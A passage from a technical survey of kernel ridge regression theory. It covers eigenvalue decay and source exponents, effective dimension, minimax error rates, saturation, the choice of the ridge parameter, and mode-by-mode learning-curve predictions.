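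The exponent α can change when the inputs have no density in d dimensions. For ten-dimensional inputs spread over a cube, the Laplace kernel has m = 5.5 and α = 1.1. If the inputs instead lie on a straight segment inside the cube, the kernel restricted to that segment is the one-dimensional Laplace kernel, and α = 2. Blanchard and Mücke (2016), in *Kernel Regression, Minimax Rates and Effective Dimensionality*, argue that high-dimensional data often concentrate on some lower-dimensional structure, so theory that assumes a bounded density in d dimensions can be far too pessimistic. They add that kernels also apply to graphs and text strings, which have no natural uniform distribution to compare with.

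Unbounded inputs can change the exponent as well. *Testing for Homogeneity with Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2008) observes that a Fourier transform swaps the input density and the kernel's spectral density without changing the eigenvalues. Heavy-tailed inputs therefore slow the decay just as a rough kernel does, even when the kernel is very smooth. For a one-dimensional input whose density has tails like |x|^(−a), the paper's bound for the Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues is a power law with an exponent just below a.

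In most of this literature α is a free parameter, and theorems hold for any value it takes. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) instead derives the exponents from the covariance of the inputs, whose variances along different directions follow a power law.

### Effective dimension

The capacity exponent matters because it determines how many eigenfunctions kernel ridge regression uses at a given ridge parameter ρ. With unlimited data, the method would minimise E[(f⋆(X) − f(X))²] + ρ‖f‖². In the eigenfunction basis this problem separates into one small problem per coefficient, and the solution multiplies the j-th coefficient of f⋆ by

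μⱼ/(μⱼ + ρ).

The factor is near 1 when μⱼ is much larger than ρ and near 0 when it is much smaller. With μⱼ = j^(−2) and ρ = 0.0001, the fit keeps 99% of the 10th coefficient, half of the 100th and 1% of the 1,000th. The effective dimension is the sum of these factors:

N(ρ) = ∑ⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + ρ).

In the example N(ρ) is about 157, while 100 eigenvalues are at least as large as ρ. For a general power law μⱼ = j^(−α), replacing the sum by an integral and substituting t = ρ^(−1/α)u gives

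N(ρ) ≤ ∫₀^∞ dt/(1 + ρt^α) = ρ^(−1/α) ∫₀^∞ du/(1 + u^α).

The last integral is at most α/(α − 1), so N(ρ) is at most a constant times ρ^(−1/α). *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (2026) carries out the same calculation, and *The Nyström method for convex loss functions* (2020) credits the bound to a 2007 paper by Caponnetto and De Vito. For the Laplace kernel with inputs spread over a ten-dimensional cube, the effective dimension grows like ρ^(−0.91), compared with only ρ^(−0.5) on the segment.

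Some authors assume a bound on the effective dimension directly. In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) require N(ρ) ≤ cρ^(−γ) for some γ between 0 and 1. The bound holds with γ = 1 for every bounded kernel, because each term of N(ρ) is at most μⱼ/ρ and the eigenvalues have a finite sum. It holds with γ = 0 if only finitely many eigenvalues are positive.

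In practice, eigenvalues need not follow a single power law. Blanchard and Mücke list sequences with logarithmic factors, plateaus with gaps between them, and changes from one power law to another, which could reflect different structure in the data at different scales. Their theorems require only that, for large j, the ratio μⱼ/μ₂ⱼ stays between two fixed numbers, the smaller at least 2. This excludes exponentially decreasing eigenvalues, which are typical of the Gaussian kernel.

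### Power spaces and the source exponent

Capacity describes the kernel and the inputs but not the target. To describe the target, we replace μⱼ in the RKHS norm by a power of μⱼ. The power space [H]^r contains the functions f = ∑ⱼ cⱼeⱼ for which

‖f‖²₍ᵣ₎ = ∑ⱼ cⱼ²/μⱼ^r

is finite. At r = 0 this is the mean square, at r = 1 it is the squared RKHS norm, and larger r gives a smaller space. A source condition assumes that f⋆ lies in [H]^r with a norm below some bound, and r is the source exponent. In *Sobolev Norm Learning Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms*, Fischer and Steinwart (2017) call the case of a target outside the RKHS the hard learning scenario. In this case r is below 1.

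On the torus with uniform inputs and the RKHS H^m, we have 1/μₖ^r = (1 + ‖k‖²)^(rm), so [H]^r is exactly H^(rm). A target in H^t therefore has the source exponent

r = t/m.

The square wave lies in H^t for t < ½. With a kernel whose space is H¹, its source exponent can be any number below ½, and with a kernel whose space is H² any number below ¼. The exponent thus measures the smoothness of the target relative to the kernel. The product αr equals (2m/d)(t/m) = 2t/d, which does not depend on m. This product determines how much of the target lies beyond the first j eigenfunctions, since

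∑_{i>j} cᵢ² ≤ μⱼ^r ‖f⋆‖²₍ᵣ₎ ~ j^(−αr).

A draw from the Gaussian process with kernel K has coefficients with variance μⱼ, so the expected value of ‖f‖²₍ᵣ₎ is ∑ⱼ μⱼ^(1−r). This sum is finite exactly when r < 1 − 1/α. With α = 2m/d and t = rm, the condition becomes t < m − d/2, which agrees with the rule that a draw is d/2 orders rougher than the functions in the RKHS.

On a region with a boundary, r = t/m still holds for r up to 1 when the inputs are uniform. Fischer and Steinwart obtain it from interpolation theory, which constructs the spaces between L² and the RKHS without using eigenfunctions. Above 1 the identity can fail, because the power space may impose extra conditions at the boundary, which according to *On the optimal shape parameter for kernel methods* (2026) theorists do not yet fully understand. For example, with the kernel min(x, y), every function in [H]² has the form Tg,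 so its derivative vanishes at x = 1. The function f(x) = x has derivatives of all orders, but its slope at 1 is 1, so it lies outside [H]². Its coefficients have size √2/((j − ½)²π²), so ‖f‖²₍ᵣ₎ is finite only for r < 3/2. A very smooth target can therefore have a modest source exponent because of its behaviour at the boundary.

When r < 1, functions in [H]^r may also be unbounded. If the eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that every function in [H]^r is bounded when ∑ⱼ μⱼ^r is finite, which requires αr > 1. On the torus this condition is t > d/2. Eigenfunctions with tall, narrow peaks can break the argument, so Fischer and Steinwart separately assume that functions in some power space are bounded. For a bounded kernel this assumption always holds at power 1, and it cannot hold at any power below 1/α.

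### The same exponents under other letters

Papers define these exponents with different letters and scalings. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) defines its exponents by the tail sum, ∑_{i>j} cᵢ² ~ j^(−αβ). With this definition, the target lies in [H]^r for every r < β, but not for r = β. For example, the square wave with an H¹ kernel has β = ½ but does not lie in [H]^½.

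| Source | Eigenvalue decay | Target smoothness | Value at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and colleagues | α | β = r | β = 1 |
| Li and colleagues | β = α | s = r | s = 1 |
| Fischer and Steinwart | p = 1/α | β = r | β = 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | γ = 1/α | β = r/2 | β = ½ |
| Blanchard and Mücke | b = α | their r = (r − 1)/2 | their r = 0 |

The condition β = ½ puts the target in the RKHS in one paper and well outside it in another, while Li and colleagues use β for the eigenvalue decay exponent, which cannot equal ½. Fischer and Steinwart also use α for the power at which functions become bounded. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the table's letters in their companion paper, *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*. The source and eigenvalue decay exponents both enter the error rates of kernel methods, so a reader has to convert the notation before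 comparing rates across papers.

### A capacity condition on the kernel's Fourier transform

The capacity exponent depends on P, which is usually unknown. In *Optimal Learning Rates for Kernel Ridge Regression with a Fourier Capacity Condition*, Talwai and Simchi-Levi (2022) replace the assumption on eigenvalues with one on the kernel's Fourier transform, which can be computed from the kernel's formula. The first of the two parts of their argument concerns approximation in the worst case over inputs. If j well-chosen linear measurements of a function with RKHS norm 1 are all zero, the largest squared value such a function can take is about j·w(j^(1/d)), where w(R) is the spectral density at frequency R. This quantity does not depend on P.

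The second part converts from the highest point to the mean square under P. The conversion factor is

s(j) = the largest value of e₁(x)² + … + eⱼ(x)² over all inputs x.

The average of this sum under P is j, so s(j) is at least j. Dividing by it gives the estimate

μⱼ ≈ j·w(j^(1/d))/s(j).

For Fourier modes, s(j) grows in proportion to j, so the estimate becomes w(j^(1/d)), which is j^(−2m/d) for a kernel whose space is H^m. Without the division, the estimate is only j^(1−2m/d), which is weaker by a factor of j. Lee and Javidi state a general bound with this slower decay for kernels with power-law Fourier decay.

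This separates the assumptions on the kernel from those on the data. The factor s(j) is the same for all kernels that share a set of eigenfunctions, and under some geometric conditions it depends only on the smallest probability that P gives to small balls. But s(j) still depends on P, and so does the source condition, which is still stated in terms of the eigenfunctions. The sharp estimates need further assumptions, chiefly that the kernel depends only on distance, that its Fourier transform roughly follows a power law and that a particular power space is on the borderline of being contained in the space of bounded functions. Even then, the exponents in the upper and lower estimates of μⱼ differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

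Talwai and Simchi-Levi illustrate the effect of P with inputs on a circle whose density vanishes at one point like θ^(2k), for a whole number k ≥ 1. For a kernel whose space is H^m, the variational formula gives μⱼ ~ j^(−2m), because the density is bounded and stays above a positive constant on part of the circle. The estimate in their example instead gives μⱼ ~ j^(−2m−2k), a faster decay than that of the Fourier transform. It takes s(j) of order j^(2k+1), because an interval of half-width h around the point has probability of order h^(2k+1), as if the circle had 2k + 1 dimensions there. The lemma behind the example assumes that the eigenfunctions are polynomials, which is impossible here for a kernel whose space is H^m. For bounded densities like this one, direct comparison with the uniform distribution gives the capacity exponent without any information about the eigenfunctions.

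## Error rates that follow from smoothness

The capacity exponent α and the source exponent r determine how fast the excess risk of kernel ridge regression falls as the sample grows. The excess risk is the sum of a bias, which arises because the ridge term shrinks the target's coefficients, and a variance, which comes from noise in the outputs. A larger ridge parameter ρ raises the bias and lowers the variance, so the best ρ makes the two about equal.

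### Bias, variance and their balance

With unlimited data, kernel ridge regression loses the fraction ρ/(μⱼ + ρ) of the target's j-th coefficient cⱼ, so the squared bias is

∑ⱼ (ρ/(μⱼ + ρ))² cⱼ².

The lost fraction is at most 1 and also at most ρ/μⱼ. It is therefore at most (ρ/μⱼ)^(r/2) for any r between 0 and 2, and the squared bias is at most

ρ^r ∑ⱼ cⱼ²/μⱼ^r = ρ^r ‖f⋆‖²₍ᵣ₎.

Noise adds the average of εᵢeⱼ(xᵢ) over the n samples to the estimate of cⱼ. This average has variance σ²/n because eⱼ has mean square 1. The ridge term also multiplies it by μⱼ/(μⱼ + ρ), so its variance is scaled by the square of that factor. The factor is between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the factor itself. Summing over j shows that the total variance is at most σ²N(ρ)/n, where the effective dimension N(ρ) is the sum of these factors. If the eigenvalues fall like j^(−α), N(ρ) is at most a constant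 times ρ^(−1/α).

If R is a bound on the norm of f⋆ in [H]^r, the excess risk is therefore at most a constant times

R²ρ^r + σ²ρ^(−1/α)/n.

The two terms are equal when ρ^(r+1/α) = σ²/(R²n), and the error is then of order

R² (σ²/(R²n))^(rα/(rα+1)).

Blanchard and Mücke give the rate in this form, where noise and sample size enter only through σ²/n. Doubling the noise variance therefore raises the error as much as halving the sample. With R and σ fixed, the error falls like n^(−rα/(rα+1)). For the kernel min(x, y) and a target in its RKHS, α = 2 and r = 1, so the rate is n^(−2/3) and using eight times as many samples divides the error by four.

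This calculation treats the eigenfunctions as orthonormal on the sample, although they are orthonormal only on average over P. A full proof must show that the sample integral operator, which averages over the training inputs, is close to the true one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) prove this in *On the Optimality of Misspecified Kernel Ridge Regression* when n exceeds ρ^(−a) by a logarithmic factor, where a is any power for which the functions in [H]^a are bounded. With the balanced ρ, this condition becomes r + 1/α > a. Sobolev kernels always satisfy it for some a, because they allow any a above 1/α.

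For a target in H^t and a kernel whose space is H^m, the product αr is 2t/d, and the rate becomes

n^(−2t/(2t+d)).

The best ridge parameter ρ depends on the kernel's order m and scales as n^(−2m/(2t+d)), but the error rate does not depend on m. At this ρ the effective dimension is about n^(d/(2t+d)), and the error is this number divided by n. With t = 2, d = 1 and 100,000 samples, kernel ridge regression in effect estimates about 10 coefficients, and the error is about 0.0001 if all constants are 1.

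### A lower bound for every method

The minimax rate is the best worst-case rate that any method can achieve over a class of targets. To show that kernel ridge regression attains it, Blanchard and Mücke construct a set of targets that n samples cannot tell apart. The functions have the form

f = δ · (±e_{J+1} ± e_{J+2} ± … ± e_{2J}),

with one function for each pattern of signs. For J ≥ 8, a combinatorial lemma supplies at least 2^(J/8) patterns such that any two differ in at least J/8 places. Each differing sign adds 4δ² to the squared distance between two functions, so the distance is at least δ²J/2.

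The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily n samples distinguish two targets. With Gaussian noise, it equals n/(2σ²) times their squared distance, so here it is at most 2nδ²J/σ². By Fano's inequality, no method can reliably identify the right function when these divergences are much smaller than the logarithm of the number of functions, which is at least (J/8) ln 2. Both bounds are proportional to J, so J cancels, and the functions cannot be reliably distinguished when δ² is a small enough multiple of σ²/n. Any method then picks a wrong pattern with positive probability and makes an error of order δ²J.

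A larger J increases this error, but the source condition limits J because the targets' squared norm in [H]^r, about δ²J · J^(αr), may not exceed R². Setting δ² = σ²/n and solving for the largest allowed J gives J ≈ (R²n/σ²)^(1/(αr+1)). The resulting error δ²J is of order R²(σ²/(R²n))^(αr/(αr+1)), which matches the upper bound for kernel ridge regression.

The lower bound holds for every method, including neural networks, but it concerns the worst target in the class. A method can do better on a smaller class of targets.

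### Sample sizes and the curse of dimensionality

Suppose the target has smoothness t = 2, all constants are 1 and the required error is 0.01. Solving n^(−4/(4+d)) = 0.01 gives n = 10^((4+d)/2).

| Inputs d | Error rate | Samples for error 0.01 | Factor in n that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−4/5) | 316 | 2.4 |
| 2 | n^(−2/3) | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| 10 | n^(−2/7) | 10⁷ | 11 |
| 100 | n^(−1/26) | 10⁵² | 67 million |

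The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, an instance of the curse of dimensionality. By the lower bound, no method can avoid this over the whole class.

Setting the constants to 1 also hides how quickly the target varies. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Matérn Regression* (Sanz-Alonso, 2026) studies periodic targets of size A that vary over a distance ℓ, with inputs spread evenly over the torus. The minimax error stays of order A² until A²nℓ^d/σ² exceeds about 1 and the inputs lie closer together than ℓ. Here nℓ^d is the average number of samples in a cube of side ℓ. With ℓ = 0.1 and σ = A, the error starts to fall at about 10 samples when d = 1 and at about 10 billion when d = 10. The smoothness determines only how fast the error falls after that.

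If the target lies in a Sobolev RKHS, then t > d/2, so the exponent 2t/(2t + d) is greater than ½. More generally, any bounded kernel guarantees a rate of n^(−1/2) or faster for targets in its RKHS, because N(ρ) is at most a constant divided by ρ, and balancing ρ against 1/(ρn) gives ρ = n^(−1/2). With constants of 1, this bound gives an error of at most 0.01 with 10,000 samples for any number of inputs, compared with 10⁵² samples for 100 inputs in the table.

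The difference comes from the assumption. With 100 inputs, 51 is the smallest whole-number order for which the Sobolev space is an RKHS, and the squared norm on the torus is then ∑ₖ (1 + ‖k‖²)^51 |cₖ|². Every term except the constant one has a weight of at least 2^51, so a function with norm 1 differs from its average by at most 2^(−51), or about 4 × 10^(−16), in mean square. The wave √2 cos(2πx₁), which depends on one input, has a squared norm of about 2 × 10¹⁵. The curse of dimensionality now appears in the constant R instead of the rate. Norms that penalise variation along the important inputs less can keep R small for such a target.

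For very smooth kernels, the dimension appears in the exponent of log n instead. When the eigenvalues of a kernel on a sphere fall exponentially, *Generalized nonparametric regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2026) gives an error bound of (log n)^(d−1)/n, even for targets outside the RKHS. Apart from the logarithmic factor, this is 1/n, the rate for estimating a single number. But for d = 10 and a million samples, the expression is about 18,000, so the bound gives no information until n is far larger.

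### Filter functions, early stopping and saturation

Ridge regression is one of several kernel methods that multiply each estimated coefficient by a factor depending on its eigenvalue. This factor is the method's filter function. For ridge regression it is the familiar μ/(μ + ρ), and for gradient flow that stops at time τ it is

1 − e^(−μτ).

Early stopping regularises because the components with small eigenvalues have barely started to grow. For small μ, the ridge filter is close to μ/ρ and the early-stopping filter is close to μτ, so a stopping time τ corresponds to a ridge parameter of 1/τ. The early-stopping filter also describes very wide neural networks that train in the kernel regime.

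Li and colleagues review the exact order of the error for gradient flow. If τ grows like n^θ with θ < α, the error is of order

n^(−rθ) + n^(−(1−θ/α)),

where the first term is the squared bias and the second the variance. The best θ gives the minimax rate. If θ is α or more, gradient flow fits the noise, and the error does not fall as any power of n.

The two filters differ for components with large eigenvalues. With τ = 1/ρ and an eigenvalue μ ten times ρ, ridge regression misses 9% of the component and gradient flow misses 0.005%. Blanchard and Mücke describe this difference using a method's qualification, the largest q for which the missing fraction is at most a constant times (ρ/μ)^q. Ridge regression has qualification 1, and gradient flow has no upper limit. A method attains the minimax rate for source exponents r up to twice its qualification, so ridge regression's rate stops improving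 once r exceeds 2, which is called saturation.

A single nonzero coefficient is enough to show why. If cⱼ is not zero, the squared bias of ridge regression is at least

(ρ/(μⱼ + ρ))² cⱼ²,

which is proportional to ρ² for small ρ, even if every other coefficient is zero. Balancing ρ² against ρ^(−1/α)/n gives n^(−2α/(2α+1)), the same rate as at r = 2. Proving that no choice of ρ does better took decades, because the lower bound must also hold for the random sample. Li, Zhang and Lin (2024), in *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression*, supply the proof for noisy data and Hölder-continuous kernels. Their bound applies to each fixed nonzero target with r ≥ 2, whereas a minimax bound concerns only the worst target in a class.

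Their experiment uses the kernel min(x, y), for which α = 2, and the target √2 sin(3πx/2). This target is an eigenfunction, so it satisfies the source condition for every r. They set ρ to a multiple of n^(−1/(r+½)) for several assumed values of r, stop gradient flow at τ = 1/ρ, and fit a power law to the average error over 100 trials at each sample size. The table compares the measured exponents for this target with the predictions from the bias and variance.

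| Assumed r | Ridge, predicted | Ridge, measured | Gradient flow, predicted | Gradient flow, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 3.0 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

If we assume a larger r, we choose a larger ρ. This reduces the error of gradient flow, because its bias is negligible for this target and its variance falls. The error of ridge regression increases as r rises above 2, because its bias, of order ρ², dominates. *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) finds the same contrast for this target in the largest error over all inputs.

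Saturation also occurs without noise. *Optimal Rates and Saturation for Noiseless Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proves that the noiseless error falls like n^(−αr), up to logarithmic factors, for r up to 2, and that the rate does not improve for larger r. The noiseless rate is much faster than the noisy one. With r = 1 and α = 4, for example, it is n^(−4) rather than n^(−4/5).

For Sobolev spaces, r = t/m, so saturation starts when the target is more than twice as smooth as the kernel. If t = 10, m = 1 and d = 1, ridge regression reaches only n^(−4/5), while the minimax rate is n^(−20/21). A smoother kernel removes the problem. Wang and Jing (2022) show in *Gaussian process regression* that, for evenly spread inputs, ridge regression attains the optimal rate with any kernel order m ≥ t/2, including orders above t, provided ρ suits the kernel.

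### Targets outside the RKHS

When the kernel is smoother than the target, the target lies outside the RKHS and r is below 1. This case is common in practice. Zhang and colleagues report source exponents far below 1 on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, for the neural tangent kernel and other common kernels. Balancing bias and variance gives the same formula as before, but the formula is harder to prove.

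Functions in [H]^r may be unbounded when r is small. The concentration inequalities in the proof require some control over the largest values of f⋆(xᵢ), so earlier authors assumed that f⋆ was bounded. Under this assumption, Fischer and Steinwart proved the expected upper bound for a wide range of r. But bounded functions form a smaller class, and for r below 1/α no matching lower bound was known, even for the most favourable kernels. Whether kernel ridge regression is optimal for every r between 0 and 1 remained open for years.

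Zhang and colleagues settle this question for Sobolev kernels. They replace boundedness with the weaker condition that |f⋆|^q has finite mean for some q slightly above 2. Functions in H^t with t < d/2 satisfy this for q up to 2d/(d − 2t). The proof splits the input space into the part where |f⋆| is below a threshold and the part where it is above. The threshold grows with n, slowly enough for the concentration inequality to work on the first part but fast enough that, with probability tending to 1, no training input falls in the second. The result covers bounded regions with a smooth boundary and input densities that lie between two positive constants. Together with the earlier results for r from 1 to 2, it implies that kernel ridge regression is optimal for all r in (0, 2].

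They also test the prediction on an unbounded function on [0, 1], a sum of sine and cosine waves whose coefficients shrink like k^(−0.9). With an H¹ kernel, this target has a source exponent of about 0.4, so the predicted error rate is n^(−4/9). The measured slope is close to 4/9 with 1,000 to 5,000 samples and noise of variance 1. They pick the best constant in ρ for this comparison, but cross-validation gives a similar slope.

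For other kernels, proofs that use only the source and capacity conditions require r + 1/α ≥ 1, as *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* points out. If functions in [H]^a are known to be bounded for some a < 1, this requirement relaxes to r + 1/α > a. Zhang and colleagues still need the condition on |f⋆|^q for general kernels, but conjecture that it always holds.

A Sobolev norm averages a function's roughness over all inputs, while a Hölder condition limits it at every point. For t between 0 and 1, the condition requires |f(x) − f(y)| to be at most a constant times ‖x − y‖^t, and for larger t it applies to the highest derivatives. Hou and Li (2026), in *Kernel Ridge Regression over Hölder Classes*, show that ridge regression with any kernel whose RKHS is norm-equivalent to H^(t+d/2) attains the optimal rate n^(−2t/(2t+d)) over the whole class. The best ridge parameter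 is of order 1/n for every t and d. The targets can be d/2 orders rougher than the functions in the RKHS, as draws from a Gaussian process are.

Norm equivalence is enough here because the error is averaged over inputs, but it is not enough for the error at a single point. Hou and Li construct translation-invariant kernels on the torus whose Fourier weights differ from the standard Sobolev weights by an arbitrarily small percentage. For suitable targets in the class and a sequence of ridge parameters that tends to zero, the bias at one point exceeds the optimal order by a factor of at least ρ^(−d/(4t+2d)), up to a constant. If t ≤ d/2, this worst-case bias does not shrink to zero. They also build a kernel from wavelets (short localised waves) that attains the optimal rate both at each point and uniformly over all inputs.

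### Choosing the ridge parameter without knowing the smoothness

The best ρ depends on r and α, which are unknown in practice. The usual remedy is to hold out part of the data, fit the function on the rest for each ρ in a grid, and keep the fit with the smallest squared error on the held-out pairs. If each grid value is half the one before, 50 values cover about 15 orders of magnitude, and one of them is within a factor of two of the best ρ. Being off by a factor of two changes the bias and the variance only by constant factors.

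If the outputs and predictions are bounded, choosing among L fits with n′ held-out pairs adds an error of order (log L)/n′, which is smaller than the error of the fits themselves. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) clips the predictions to a fixed range to keep them bounded, and proves that the selected fit has the same error rate as the best one, up to constants, if the grid covers the best ρ. The procedure therefore reaches the rate that the smoothness allows without estimating the smoothness.

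Cross-validation repeats the fit on several splits of the data and averages the held-out errors. Wang, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Regularization for Random Features*, evaluate it on an approximation of kernel ridge regression that replaces the kernel with a finite number of random features. Five-fold cross-validation over 16 values of ρ requires 80 fits. The ρ it selects gives an average root-mean-square test error of 0.694 over 12 trials, compared with 0.677 for the ρ that minimises the test error.

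Wang and colleagues propose a rule for choosing ρ that does not split the data. It is one of a family of methods, named after the statistician Oleg Lepskii, that compare fits at different values of ρ. Two fits whose errors come mainly from noise should differ by about as much as the noise explains, so a larger difference indicates bias. Lepskii's original approach compares all pairs of fits, but Wang and colleagues compare only fits at neighbouring values of ρ on a grid that is uniform in 1/ρ. They compute the noise threshold from an effective dimension estimated on the data. If r + 1/α > 1, their rule attains the best rate up to logarithmic factors without knowledge of r or α.

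The kernel's bandwidth and order also need choosing. Sanz-Alonso shows that a bandwidth longer than the distance ℓ over which the target varies does not worsen the error rate, if ρ is tuned and the target is at most twice as smooth as the kernel. A bandwidth that is far too short can add error. Long bandwidths and high orders both make the linear system harder to solve accurately. With t = 1, d = 1 and 1,000 samples, the best ρ is on the order of 0.01 for a kernel of order 1, 10^(−10) for order 5 and 10^(−16) for order 8, which is about the size of the rounding error in double precision.

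## Learning curves predicted mode by mode

A learning curve gives the average excess risk of one kernel on one task as the sample size n grows, whereas minimax rates describe the hardest target in a class and leave out the constants. For kernel ridge regression, a few closed equations predict the whole curve, constants included. Their inputs are the kernel eigenvalues μⱼ, the target's coefficients cⱼ, the noise variance σ² and the ridge parameter ρ. The equations treat each eigenfunction, or mode, separately, except that all modes share one number that depends on n.

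### Learnability and the equations

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) builds the equations on a quantity called learnability. For a target f with mean square 1 and a fitted function f̂, learnability is the average of f(X)·f̂(X) over new inputs X and training samples. It is 0 without data and 1 for a perfect fit, and for an eigenfunction it always lies between 0 and 1.

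When ρ = 0, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthonormal functions add up to n, and a positive ridge parameter lowers the total. The sum is n because the minimum-norm interpolant projects the target onto the n-dimensional space spanned by K(·, x₁), …, K(·, xₙ), and the learnabilities sum to the trace of this projection. Raising one mode's eigenvalue can therefore only help that mode and hurt the others, and no kernel can do well on every function in a basis. Simon and colleagues checked the identity on a circle of ten points, with each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The learnabilities summed to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks.

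To find the individual learnabilities, they assume that independent Gaussian variables could replace the eigenfunctions without changing the average error. The learnability of mode j is then

Lⱼ = μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ),

where the number κ is the same for all modes and solves

∑ⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ) + nρ/κ = n.

On average, ridge regression on a finite sample shrinks the coefficients as it would with unlimited data, but with a larger ridge parameter κ in place of ρ. The sum in the second equation is the effective dimension N(κ), so κ = ρ/(1 − N(κ)/n) when ρ is positive. If N(κ) is much smaller than n, κ is close to ρ. If ρ = 0, κ is the value at which the effective dimension equals the sample size.

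The average squared error on new pairs, noise included, is

A · (∑ⱼ (1 − Lⱼ)² cⱼ² + σ²), where A = n/(n − ∑ⱼ Lⱼ²).

Subtracting σ² gives the excess risk. The factor A is always above 1 and measures how much the fit amplifies noise and the unlearned part of the target.

Peter Sollich derived this error formula in 2001 for Gaussian process regression. Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan derived it again in 2020 with methods from statistical physics and connected it to wide neural networks. In the same year, Arthur Jacot and colleagues used random matrix theory to estimate the error from the training data alone. In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021), Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues prove an asymptotic formula for a related model with Gaussian inputs and find that it matches the learning curves of several real datasets. For kernels on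 real data the equations remain an approximation, since eigenfunctions are not independent Gaussian variables. In the experiments of Simon and colleagues, the equations still agreed well with kernel regression and with trained networks of width 500, on synthetic inputs and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### An example with three modes

Suppose the kernel has only three modes, with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and ρ = 0. The table gives the solution for one and two samples. Its last three rows show the noise-free error when the target is one of the eigenfunctions.

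| | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.342 | 0.029 |
| Learnability, eigenvalue 1 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Learnability, eigenvalue 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Learnability, eigenvalue 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Factor A | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Error, target with eigenvalue 1 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| Error, target with eigenvalue 0.1 | 1.52 | 0.26 |
| Error, target with eigenvalue 0.01 | 2.40 | 2.83 |

In each column the learnabilities add up to n. The equations are not accurate for one or two real samples, but the same numbers apply if each mode stands for a block of 1,000 modes with equal eigenvalues and n is 1,000 or 2,000. The equations become exact for large blocks of this kind.

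Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1, so several entries are worse than having no data. The fit uses modes with larger eigenvalues to reproduce the training values of a mode with a small eigenvalue, so its predictions are wrong at new inputs. Simon and colleagues show that, without a ridge, the error initially rises with n for every mode whose eigenvalue is below ∑μⱼ²/(2∑μⱼ), which is 0.455 here. Any kernel with infinitely many modes has such modes, because its eigenvalues tend to zero.

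With noise, adding data can also increase the excess risk. If the target is the mode with eigenvalue 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, the excess risk rises from 0.32 with one sample to 0.41 with two, because A doubles and the bias was already small. Setting ρ to 0.079 raises κ to 0.2 and lowers the excess risk at n = 2 to 0.11.

The training error is (ρ/κ)² times the error on new pairs. In the last case the factor is 0.15, so a training error of 0.033 corresponds to a test error of 0.214. As ρ tends to zero the training error vanishes, whatever the test error is. Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, conclude from this that training error has little value for predicting generalisation. This is true of the raw training error, but multiplying it by (κ/ρ)² gives the test error, and κ depends on the kernel and the data. Liu and colleagues bound the error for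 a finite sample without the Gaussian assumption, using the gaps between eigenvalues. Their bound compares the kernel matrix with that of an ideal sample, which is unavailable in practice. In their experiments the error grows with the rank of the eigenvector that the target follows, as the equations for κ also predict.

### Spectral bias

Spectral bias, the tendency to learn modes with large eigenvalues first, follows from Lⱼ = μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ). The learnability Lⱼ is an S-shaped function of log μⱼ with its midpoint at μⱼ = κ. More samples lower κ, which shifts the curve towards smaller eigenvalues without changing its shape. For μⱼ = j^(−2) and ρ = 0, the 100th mode reaches learnability ½ at about 157 samples, which is the effective dimension at κ = μ₁₀₀. For common translation-invariant kernels and uniform inputs on the torus, the large eigenvalues belong to low frequencies, so kernel ridge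 regression learns the slowly varying part of the target first.

Functions with small eigenvalues can take too many samples to learn in practice. One example is the parity function on d inputs, each +1 or −1, which is the product of all the inputs. For odd d and a rotation-invariant kernel, which depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product, Simon and colleagues identify 2^(d−1) eigenfunctions, including parity itself, that are at least as learnable as parity. Since all learnabilities add up to at most n, the number of samples, parity's learnability is at most n/2^(d−1), and its error is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². With 31 inputs, reaching an error of 0.25 takes at least about 537 million samples.

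Spectral bias also appears over training time, because gradient flow fits modes with large eigenvalues first. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues observed that a network's test error after a given number of training steps barely depended on the size of the training set until the network had fitted all of it. Simon and colleagues explain this by treating a stopping time τ as a ridge parameter of 1/τ. For power-law eigenvalues, κ is close to 1/τ early in training, so time limits what the method learns and extra samples make little difference. Later, κ settles at its value for ρ = 0, which depends on n, and further training changes little. Kernel regression on MNIST showed the same pattern that Simon and colleagues found for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

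### Exponents measured on images

If the eigenvalues follow the power law μⱼ ~ j^(−α) and ρ = 0, then κ is of order n^(−α). The method learns roughly the first n modes and misses the rest. For a target that is not too smooth, the noiseless error is therefore of the same order as

∑_{j>n} cⱼ².

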